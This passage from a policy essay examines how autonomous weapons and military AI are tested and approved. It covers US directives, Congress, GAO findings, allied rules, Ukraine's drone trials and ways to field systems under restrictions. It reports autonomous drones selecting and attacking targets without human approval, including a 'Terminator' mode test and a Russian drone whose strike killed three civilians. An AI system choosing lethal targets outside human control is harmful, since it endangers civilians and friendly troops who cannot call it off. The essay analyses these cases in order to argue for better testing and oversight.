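The presidential memorandum orders national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, but it also requires them to test AI systems rigorously and ensure that people can control them. Officials had 120 days to send standard test methods to the White House for review, and they may classify some of those methods. The memorandum also proposes an AI test range, if Congress funds it. It does not mention human-machine teaming, so the Pentagon could comply fully without requiring trials of people and machines working together.

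People who have worked on the issue disagree about how worrying the revision is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, Senator Ruben Gallego fears that the Pentagon will move too fast to think through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose job included updating the directive in 2022, is less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But the Army wanted Patriot to be reliable too, and it still went to war without fixing faults that its own tests had found.

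The directive's 2023 text sets out how a service can get permission to field weapons that attack without an operator's approval. The Congressional Research Service confirms that US policy does not prohibit such weapons. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator has always been in the loop, but the text is less restrictive than that.

### What Congress has added, and may add

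So far, Congress has mainly required the Pentagon to report what it is doing. The Pentagon must report changes to the directive, and a law passed for fiscal 2025 requires an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence act for fiscal 2026 also requires it to report waivers. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, as reproduced in AGORA, gives the defence secretary 30 days after a waiver to tell the defence committees which weapon it covers, why the Pentagon granted it and how long it should last. The notice must be unclassified, but it can have a classified annex.

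This makes it harder to use waivers quietly. However, a unit could have the weapon for almost a month before Congress learns of the waiver, and the section gives Congress no power to block the waiver. The reporting duty also covers only waivers, so the service has nothing to report if a weapon is exempt from senior review or if its tests were too easy.

The Senate's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would go much further. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished the draft on 10 June. The draft would write the existing senior review into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by rewriting a directive. It would set testing criteria, require that people be able to supervise and stop the weapons, and require records of how the weapons selected their targets. It would also create a central repository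 of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The repository could be the most useful part for joint trials. Patriot crews reported near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, twelve years before the fatal shootdowns. Test planners with access to such reports could recreate each near miss in the next trial. But the repository would work only if units reported their own mistakes, and they may not report them if they expect punishment.

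The House committee's version, from the same month, is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have to update its own policy while considering many of the same issues. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*, a House amendment also calls for updated policy on AI that recommends or "materially" influences decisions to use force. That could fill a gap in Directive 3000.09, which does not treat software that only suggests targets as a weapon.

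#### Who would run the tests?

The Senate bill would also create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. A congressional staffer told Breaking Defense (2026) that the command would receive "some test and evaluation authorities" and limited powers to buy equipment. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills, describes the commander as the main operational test authority for these systems.

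If that is right, the arrangement would have a clear advantage, because a command that trains units with robots could easily arrange trials with those units. But it would bring back a problem that the Blue Ribbon Defense Panel's staff found in the Army in 1970, when the testers belonged to the command that developed the equipment. A commander whose job is to build up autonomous forces has a reason to want the robots to pass. The Senate bill would also make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that the weapons work in realistic conditions, which might provide an independent check if the office had enough people.

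None of this is law yet. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported on 17 November that Congress still had to negotiate and pass a final version, with little time left before Democrats take control of both chambers. The delay is mainly over the size of the defence budget and military action against Iran, so the testing provisions could fail for unrelated reasons.

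### Fewer people to check the tests

While Congress debated new duties for DOT&E, the Pentagon cut the office's staff. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. It previously had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians, according to Military Times (2025). Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that he told the office's acting head to eliminate those functions immediately and sent civilians on loan from the armed services back to their own services.

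The office had 173 weapons programmes on its oversight list in 2025. If all its civilian staff had been evaluators, the number of programmes per evaluator would have risen from about two to almost six. The actual number is probably higher, because some staff do administrative work.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examined the effects a year later. The changes had streamlined some processes, but the remaining evaluators had more work than they could handle, and some were responsible for kinds of weapons they did not know well. They told the auditors that soldiers were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. The office also lost access to some test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

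These warnings come from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and the public summary identifies no particular weapon that went wrong as a result. The services' own test agencies still run the tests. But an outside evaluator is most useful when a service wants to interpret a bad result generously, as the Army did with the Sergeant York. An evaluator with six programmes and little knowledge of radar would struggle to challenge that kind of interpretation. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

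Evaluators also worried that the services might use a faster purchasing route, called the middle tier of acquisition, to avoid some operational tests. Directive 3000.09 requires tests whatever route a service takes, but with fewer evaluators, the office is less likely to notice if a service doesn't comply.

#### Policies that bring users in late

An earlier GAO audit, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), found weaknesses in the Pentagon's test policies. It compared them with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test repeatedly during development, keep detailed digital models of their products and collect feedback from users throughout. The policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but those for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons, largely did not.

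All 13 of GAO's recommendations were still open in March 2026. The Pentagon and the services agreed with seven, partly agreed with five, and rejected the one that matters most for joint trials, which was that the Navy should require testers to arrange for continuing input from users. The Navy plans only to recommend that programme managers invite fleet representatives to their test planning teams. Most of the other revisions should be finished by the end of 2026 or 2027, and one by January 2028.

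#### Monitoring after release

Senior reviewers must also verify that somebody will monitor a weapon after fielding. A third GAO report, from October 2026, suggests that many AI projects are not ready for such monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials on ten projects, including weapons and software for identifying targets. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment.

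Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common the problem is, and some were at an early stage. But the Pentagon also lacks people to help. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were incomplete. Directive 3000.09 requires reviewers to check weapons with AI against that plan.

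### Britain and Australia

In November 2024, Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that covers unarmed systems as well as weapons. Project teams must gather evidence that a system is safe and reliable throughout its life, and senior officers in each part of the ministry are responsible for how that part uses AI. Riskier projects need approval from higher up.

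Linking approval to risk has an advantage over the American exemptions, because a drone that bombs targets near friendly troops could receive close scrutiny even if a person selects every target. But JSP 936 leaves much of the choice of tests to each project team, which could require a joint trial or rely on simulation and a few demonstrations.

In 2019, Australia told other governments that it uses a "system of control", a series of checks that starts with a weapon's design and continues through testing, legal review, operator training and the orders for a particular mission. This suits human-machine teams because the checks continue after the weapon is approved. A commander can still restrict a robot that passed its tests if the soldiers nearby have never worked with it. However, the checks don't include a staged joint trial.

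### International law

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that develop or acquire a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article binds Britain and Australia. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before development of the weapons that need senior approval, and a full review before fielding.

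A legal reviewer often needs trial results. Suppose only 20 per cent of an air-defence system's "hostile" labels are right, as in the earlier calculation. Using it without further checks might be lawful over empty sea during a war, but not near an airport full of civilian aircraft. The reviewer can't judge this without knowing the error rates and the conditions in which testers measured them. But Article 36 doesn't prescribe any particular test. Each state reviews its own weapons and can keep the results secret.

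A weapon can also pass a legal review and still endanger its own side. The law of war mainly protects civilians and people who are no longer fighting, such as prisoners and the wounded. It largely leaves armies to prevent accidental attacks on their own soldiers. A lawyer might approve the trench drone because the machine gun is a lawful target and no civilians are nearby, without asking what the platoon would do when it heard the warning.

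#### The Geneva decision

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons. In November 2026, they agreed to spend two more years developing rules. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules quickly, while the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. Decisions require every member's agreement, so the November agreement left open whether the rules will be binding.

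For now, the decision doesn't require any testing. The eventual rules might not cover joint trials either, since the debate has focused on human control and protecting civilians. They could still affect which weapons armies need to test. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on using autonomous weapons against people. Under such a ban, the two farm robots would be illegal unless a person selected each target, however well they performed with the platoon.

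The United States issued a political declaration on military AI in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The declaration calls for appropriate and rigorous testing, but it isn't binding and lets each state decide what counts as such testing.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who must test | With whom | Who judges the result | Who can waive it |
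|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | The armed service responsible for the weapon | Trained operators, but no particular unit or its neighbours | The service, plus three senior officials for some autonomous weapons | The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the tests |
| US manual on operational testing of AI (2024) | The services' operational test agencies | The human-machine team, with no requirement to include neighbouring units | The test agencies, with DOT&E overseeing listed programmes | DOT&E can approve exceptions for listed programmes |
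| Britain's JSP 936 (2024) | The project team | Largely for the project to decide | Senior officers, with higher approval for riskier projects | The ministry, because this is its own policy |
| Australia's system of control (2019) | The defence department and armed forces | Operators, with no set joint trial | Officials and commanders at successive stages | The government, because this is policy |
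| Article 36 | Nobody, although states must carry out a legal review | Not specified | The state that wants the weapon | Nobody, in states that have joined the protocol |
| Geneva decision (2026) | Nobody yet | Not decided | Not decided | Not decided |

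## Should systems be fielded first and tested in combat?

Fielding first is easiest to justify when troops are already dying for lack of a system and its mistakes would mostly waste a cheap machine, and hardest for a weapon that chooses its own targets near friendly soldiers or civilians. Ukraine, the usual example of fielding first, does test many drones on a range before buying them in quantity. The tests are short, though, and the published pass mark for its latest trials includes no requirement to spare friendly forces.

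### The cost of waiting

In a war, people die while a system is in trials. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line because the army is badly outnumbered. If a robot can carry ammunition to a trench, a soldier has to carry it instead for each week the robot spends on a test range.

An army can compare two costs:

Deaths from waiting = lives the system would save per month × months of delay

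Deaths from skipping the trial = chance of a serious fault × deaths it would cause before anyone fixed it × chance that the trial would have found it

Suppose a gun that shoots down drones would save two lives a month, and a trial would take three months. Waiting for the trial would then lose six lives. Suppose also that there is a one in four chance that the gun has a fault that would kill ten friendly soldiers, and that the trial would find such a fault four times out of five. The trial would then save two lives on average (0.25 × 10 × 0.8), fewer than the six lost by waiting, so the army should field the gun without it.

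The answer changes in peacetime, because the gun would save nobody during those three months. It also changes if the trial is shorter. Delaying the gun for a two-week trial would lead to about one death, but the trial would save an average of one and a half lives if it found the fault three times out of five. The deaths caused by delay are therefore as much a reason to shorten trials as to skip them.

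These numbers are invented, and an army rarely knows the chance of a fault it hasn't looked for. The calculation also gives a bystander's death the same weight as a soldier's, which many people would reject.

#### An enemy who won't wait

Equipment can also become outdated during a trial. In *Project Agincourt and the New US Autonomous Warfare Command*, Ryan quotes Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, as saying in September 2026 that better technology sometimes appears before the army has finished buying the previous kind. The British MP Tugendhat writes in *The Lesson of Agincourt* that Ukrainian companies redesign the bodies of attack drones within months and their guidance software within days.

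A change in the enemy's equipment can make test results outdated. For example, radio jammers don't work against drones steered through a fibre-optic cable. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that these drones now make up 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. If Russia had spent that period perfecting a radio jammer, it would not have worked against most of the Guard's drones by the time it was fielded.

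This argument is weaker when the enemy has to see a weapon before countering it. A trial at home then does not shorten the weapon's useful life, whereas early use in combat gives the enemy wreckage to study. Ukrainian specialists have read the target code on a crashed Russian drone's computer because it was not encrypted.

#### Realism and cheap failures

Combat is the most realistic test because the enemy is trying to win, the operators are as tired and frightened as they are ever likely to be, and situations arise that no planner would have thought to script.

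Cheap uncrewed machines make it easier to learn by fielding systems first. Tugendhat says a Ukrainian interceptor drone costs $1,000 to $3,000 and that factories make more than 1,000 a day. If one fails, another can replace it, and no crew dies. Predator and JSTARS, which were useful before they passed their operational tests, support this argument for machines that gather information. But even with nobody on board, a $1,000 drone carrying a grenade can kill a soldier standing next to its target.

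### How the Pentagon treats delay

In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*. Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape* quotes its central claim: "Our major risk is risk-avoidance." The policy let colonels and Navy captains buy and test drones themselves. It also called for realistic practice. Harper reports that Hegseth expected combat training in 2026 to include "force-on-force drone wars", which supporters of joint trials would welcome.

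#### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth went further in a memorandum signed on 28 September 2026, which aims to speed up approval of counter-drone equipment. Much of this equipment protects bases, and some of it is only a sensor or a jammer, so the memorandum is not a general policy on autonomous weapons. According to ExecutiveGov, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the counter-drone task force. If an authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must tell Hegseth's office.

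A corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance followed on 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction".

An official who approves a jammer that later disrupts an airliner will probably be blamed. If the official refuses the jammer and a drone then kills people at the base, few people will connect the deaths to that decision. The memorandum reduces this imbalance by making the official record the refusal.

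The department's announcement, as reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, describes a duty to explain a denial but no such duty for an approval. An official with incomplete test results and a deadline may therefore find it easier to approve than to deny.

However, the memorandum still requires testing. Officials may issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals only when tests support a finding of low or manageable risk. The memorandum also leaves the rules on operational use unchanged and does not authorise anyone to compromise the safety of the public or troops.

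The section on reusing results matters more for human-machine teams. It bars a service from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This saves time when two bases are alike. But a jammer that was safe at a base with no drones could disable friendly drones at a base that relies on them. To repeat the review, officials would have to treat the nearby drones as a material change, and an official in a hurry might not. It is also unclear whether different counter-drone systems work together. In June 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general refocused an existing review on that question (DoD Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, 2026).

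#### Project Agincourt

Project Agincourt applies a similar urgency to autonomous systems of all kinds. Hegseth launched it on 30 September 2026 to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Under the October letter from its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, the Pentagon will use results from competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems it expands and "which are cut", according to MeriTalk.

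Two of those three sources of evidence don't involve combat. The letter also states that "Urgency does not excuse imprecision", which any tester could endorse (quoted in The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*). West and Strasiser describe operational units as "incubators" for the new systems, so soldiers should be involved early.

Portal Obronny's *Pentagon utworzył dowództwo wojny autonomicznej. JAWC ma wdrażać AI i drony* reports that Hegseth, who announced Project Agincourt in a speech, wanted to try the systems in realistic exercises and, where possible, in combat. Neither the speech nor the published quotations make clear whether a system must do well in exercises before it goes to war. If it must, the project could become, in effect, a staged joint trial, but if combat can come first, it is a policy of fielding first.

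Who judges the evidence also matters. National Law Review says one task force is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. This creates the same conflict of interest as the Senate's proposed command, because the people testing the robots also have to deploy them. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists deadlines for nominating a commander and setting up careers in robotics, but none for testing.

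The US Air Force has begun buying drone wingmen before it knows how people and machines will fight together. In June 2026, it ordered both competing designs into production, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. The first two aircraft arrived at a base in Nevada by late September for experiments on how to use them alongside crewed jets. Experimenting first is less risky than sending them to war untested, but the Air Force wants more than 150 by the end of the decade, so a late design change would be expensive.

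### What Ukraine does

Ukraine's system depends on quick feedback between soldiers and manufacturers. Brave1, a government defence-technology programme, connects start-ups with front-line units, which can report what failed and soon receive a modified version. According to LB.ua's *Міноборони протестувало нове покоління FPV-дронів* (2026), the defence ministry spends 80 per cent of the relevant resources on systems that battlefield data shows to be effective and 20 per cent on new technology.

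The ministry also tests drones before it buys them. In trials announced in April 2026, eight manufacturers flew new attack drones up to 25 kilometres while testers jammed them in several ways. Only some of the drones completed every task. The ministry uses a different test method for each class of drone, and begins contracting for a drone once it has passed its tests.

#### The September trials

In September 2026, the ministry and Brave1 announced their first large trial of automatic guidance using a single scenario and a fixed pass mark. According to Censor.NET's *Міноборони та Brave1 випробували дрони з ШІ-донаведенням*, each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock on and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits. Six of the seven companies passed, and the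 testers recommended their products for purchase.

This was a real test, because a company could fail it and one did. It was also short. If a drone's true chance of hitting is p, its chance of passing is:

P(at least two hits in three) = 3p² − 2p³

A drone that hits its target half the time has a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and one that hits 30 per cent of the time still has about a 20 per cent chance. The test is reasonable for a cheap weapon that Ukraine needs now, because a miss usually loses only the drone and the army can later stop buying a poor model.

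The trial would be a poor standard for safety around friendly troops. The published pass mark covers only hits on the target, and the companies made at most 21 attempts in total. Even if every drone had flown past a friendly vehicle without attacking it, the true rate of attacks on friendly vehicles could have been as high as 13 per cent. Having a friendly vehicle drive near the target would have made the trial much more informative at little extra cost.

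The ministry says a person always decides to use the weapon. RBC-Ukraine reports that military personnel will choose whether to use automatic guidance on each mission. But choosing to switch on guidance isn't the same as choosing the target. The lack of a friend-or-foe test matters far more if the pilot only sends the drone towards an area and leaves it to find a vehicle.

According to the ministry, hits made with AI guidance increased tenfold between the start of the year and September. The increase is strong evidence that units find the guidance useful enough to keep using. It doesn't show that the guidance became more accurate, because hits would also rise tenfold if ten times as many drones carried it. LB.ua's *У Brave1 розповіли як тестують донаведення дронів на рухомі наземні цілі* (2026) reports that Ukrainian forces use more than 70 systems with AI and machine vision, so a system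 that performs badly could also go unnoticed in an overall total.

#### The "Terminator" test

According to UNIAN, Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, chief executive of the Ukrainian manufacturer Aero Center, told New Scientist about a much riskier experiment, a one-off test of fully autonomous quadcopters. The drones flew to the front line, then switched to a "Terminator" mode in which they were meant to find and attack any target in a set area. Human pilots later inspected the area with other drones and found a couple of dead Russian soldiers. The company concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them.

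As a trial, this established very little. Nobody appears to have seen the attacks, and any deaths may have had other causes. The account doesn't compare the drones with human pilots or say how many drones found no target. Kokhanovskyi also sells drones, so he has an interest in their reputation. If his account is right, the test shows that such a drone can kill, but not that it can recognize people it shouldn't attack. An order to attack anything in an area is safe for friendly troops only if they are all outside it.

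The test does not appear to reflect normal practice. A Ukrainian commander said in the same coverage that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and that people make the key decisions.

### Keeping drones clear of friendly troops

The best public evidence on friendly fire in Ukraine concerns soldiers attacking their own side's drones. UNIAN's summary of a Business Insider investigation reports that soldiers sometimes shoot or jam any drone they notice because they can't tell whose it is, and that some carry scissors to cut the cables of fibre-optic drones. Nobody knows how many Ukrainian drones are lost this way. Mykyta Rozhkov of the manufacturer Frontline Robotics calls friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front, but thinks it can be sensible to shoot down an unknown drone less than 100 metres away.

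He has a good point, because a soldier may die if he wrongly spares a hostile drone, whereas wrongly shooting a friendly one costs the army some money. This trade-off depends on the drone being cheap and uncrewed, and would be indefensible for a crewed helicopter.

Baker, in *Ukraine's electronic warfare fight against Russian drones is so chaotic*, explains that many Ukrainian and Russian drones use the same frequencies, so jamming one side's drones can also jam the other's. Interceptor drone pilots also have trouble telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhiy Beskrestnov, cited in 112.ua's *Why Ukraine's Anti-Drone Systems Sometimes Target Their Own UAVs*, says that crews have very little time to identify an aircraft and that pilots often hesitate to attack an unfamiliar one.

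Ukrainian units reduce the danger by messaging their neighbours to agree when and from which direction a drone will fly. Delta, Ukraine's online battle-management system, also has a layer for tracking the army's own drones. Both methods are practical, but the information has to reach the soldier with the scissors, and it may be out of date if an autonomous drone changes its route.

Ground robots seem to have less trouble with friendly fire. A director of the manufacturer DevDroid described such incidents involving its robots as small accidents, though a manufacturer may not hear about every loss.

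These losses can't be used to estimate how often autonomous drones attack their own soldiers, a figure that neither army seems to have published. If Ukrainian drones rarely do so, the reason may be that the guidance works well, that people choose most targets, or that the drones usually strike well beyond friendly positions. An army that copied the drones but sent them into a town alongside its infantry would no longer have that distance to protect its soldiers.

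### The price of learning in combat

#### Poor records

Combat shows whether a unit likes a weapon sooner than it shows how often the weapon makes mistakes. Mistakes are hard to count because an attack drone usually destroys itself along with much of the evidence, and the enemy may hold the ground where it fell. Soldiers may also misreport what happened. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies* describes Russian units that shot down their own drones because nobody had told them the flight paths, then presented the wreckage as Ukrainian to collect a reward. UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian government project, so it has reason to publicise Russian incompetence, but it attributes the story to The Moscow Times. If the account is right, these friendly-fire losses were recorded as successes.

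Many drones send video until the moment of impact, so supporters of fielding first can argue that drones provide unusually good records. This is true of piloted drones with a working link, but less so of autonomous drones that fly without one, whose decisions most need checking. An army could improve the record by storing a copy of each drone's target list before launch and comparing it with whatever a second drone sees afterwards.

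Trials can also produce poor records. The official account of the US Army's robotic breaching event, for example, mentioned no failures. But trial organisers can repeat a run and count how often the system attacked nothing or the wrong thing, while a unit in combat has more urgent things to do.

#### People who did not agree to the test

On 6 July 2026, about half a dozen small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Hindustan Times, found that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. One drone's software selected its target, most likely propane tanks it had been trained to recognise. It missed the tanks and hit an apartment block instead, where its explosion caught people who had taken cover beside the wall. Three civilians died: a 19-year-old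 student and two men aged 41 and 48.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. No Russian unit was working beside the drone, so this wasn't a failure of human-machine teaming. It also doesn't show that a person would have done better, because a piloted drone can miss too. The Russian operators had chosen a petrol station in a city as the target, so more testing might only have helped them hit it.

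The strike does show that an error can harm people who never accepted the risks of a new weapon, such as those sheltering by that wall. The drone had no radio link, so no operator could have called it off. Laurent Gisel of the Red Cross, quoted in Savage Minds' *Autonomous Weapons and Killer Robots*, raises the same concern about changes after launch, when civilians may enter the area or a soldier who was a lawful target may surrender or be wounded.

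Neither civilians nor troops agreed to be test subjects, although troops accept more danger. Those who favour fielding first reply that nobody asks soldiers whether they agree to go without a useful weapon, and that civilians also die when air defences arrive late. This reply is strong for a jammer that protects a city but weaker for an attack drone, which usually endangers different people from those it protects.

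*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calls on Congress to set a minimum level of human involvement in decisions to kill. It also accepts that autonomy is valuable where communications fail. These positions are hard to combine, because a person can't approve a drone's actions during an attack if communications are down. Requiring a person to choose the target before launch would still allow much of what Ukraine does but rule out the "Terminator" mode. The Patriot and *Gettysburg* shootdowns are a warning that human approval alone would not make a system safe.

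#### Losing a useful system

An early accident can harm an army beyond the deaths it causes. After the second Patriot shootdown, for example, commanders restricted the system so heavily that it became almost useless, even though it had mostly worked. If a robot shoots a fellow soldier, troops may likewise refuse to walk in front of any robot, including a better one.

The opposing argument is that soldiers also learn to trust a machine by using it, which they can't do while it is still in a test programme. But they could gain that experience by using the machine early in training, without first encountering its faults in combat. In August 2026, an American cavalry company practised against Ukrainian drones at an exercise in Germany, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Commander Shares How His Unit Countered Ukrainian Drones* (2026). Armies can use such exercises to bring recent combat experience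 into a trial without having to fight a war themselves.

### Compromises

An army can also field a system with restrictions and remove them as evidence accumulates. Different restrictions suit different systems:

| Restriction | Systems it suits | Emergency that could justify it | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional approval | Sensors, jammers and base defences that have passed basic safety tests | Drones are attacking a base with no other defence | The main danger is one that nobody has tested |
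| Release to one unit | Robots that carry supplies, scout or clear mines | Soldiers are dying in a job that the robot could do | Serious faults are too rare for one unit to meet |
| Limits on place and target | Drones that attack vehicles far beyond friendly positions | Jamming has made piloted drones nearly useless | Friends, enemies and civilians are mixed together |
| Approval that expires | Software that changes every few weeks | The enemy has a new weapon that existing defences can't stop | Troops would be defenceless if approval lapsed |

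#### Conditional approval

The counter-drone memorandum already allows this, and it is a sensible way to get a mostly tested system to a base under attack. The conditions have to be specific enough to check, such as "do not jam while friendly drones are flying" rather than "use with caution," so that operators know exactly when to stop.

Officials may stop enforcing the conditions while they still apply. The Army's push for a conditional release of Patriot software after its post-war test is a warning of this risk. Each condition should therefore have a named person responsible for it and a consequence if the promised repair doesn't arrive.

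#### Release to one unit

Project Agincourt's plan to use operational units as "incubators" could work this way. The approach suits a supply robot well, because one unit can learn how often the robot gets stuck or blocks a road before the army buys a thousand. Neighbouring units should also know how the robot behaves, since it may surprise them.

Armies should expand their use of autonomous systems gradually. Suppose one unit's armed robots meet friendly soldiers 200 times a month and never attack them in three months. After 600 encounters without an error, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1 in 200. If the army then gave the robots to ten such units, there would be 2,000 encounters a month and, at the upper limit, ten attacks on friendly soldiers. Expanding to three units first would expose fewer soldiers while the army learned whether the true rate was much lower.

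#### Limits on place and target

Limiting where autonomous weapons operate can replace some of the testing, because a drone can't attack friendly forces that are nowhere near it. Ramos would set the limits by environment, and thinks autonomous weapons may work over open ocean as well as in the sky. The general idea is sound, but commanders should base the limits on who is likely to be there, since an empty stretch of desert may be safer than a busy air corridor.

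Limiting the type of target isn't enough by itself. The Zaporizhzhia drone was apparently trained to attack a particular kind of object, but it attacked in a city. A safer rule would allow attacks only on armoured vehicles, only inside a marked area far from homes and friendly positions, and only for an hour. Testers would still have to check that the drone stays inside the area when someone jams its navigation, but they can do this quickly and without a large exercise.

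Fielding systems first and testing them in combat offers the most to Ukraine, where jamming defeats many piloted drones and much of the fighting takes place across a wide zone that few people can safely enter. An army that wants robots to clear houses with its infantry gains the least from this approach.

#### Approvals that expire

If approval to field a system expires after 90 days, those who want to keep the system must show what it has done so far, whereas approval that continues until somebody objects leaves critics to show that the system is dangerous. A 90-day limit also suits drone warfare. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* describes technology changing on about that timescale, so an older approval may apply to software that nobody still uses.

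A defensive system shouldn't shut down in the middle of an attack because its approval has expired. Commanders could be allowed to extend an approval once, for a few weeks, if they sign a statement explaining why. This would resemble the counter-drone memorandum's requirement that officials sign their refusals.

#### What an emergency can't excuse

An emergency can justify skipping a three-month trial, but it usually leaves time for a one-day test. Before fielding the two armed farm robots, an army could spend a day on a range with the guns disconnected. The soldiers who will use the robots could plant a few false labels, send someone from their own side into the zone and press the stop button. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems, which pose different risks to people than crewed ones do. That change could make quick tests easier to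 arrange.

If the robots failed even that test and the platoon was about to be overrun, its commander might still reasonably use them. But the commander should use them as separate weapons instead of teammates and keep every soldier out of their zone. Once the attack was over, the emergency would no longer justify the risk, and the robots should go back to the range.
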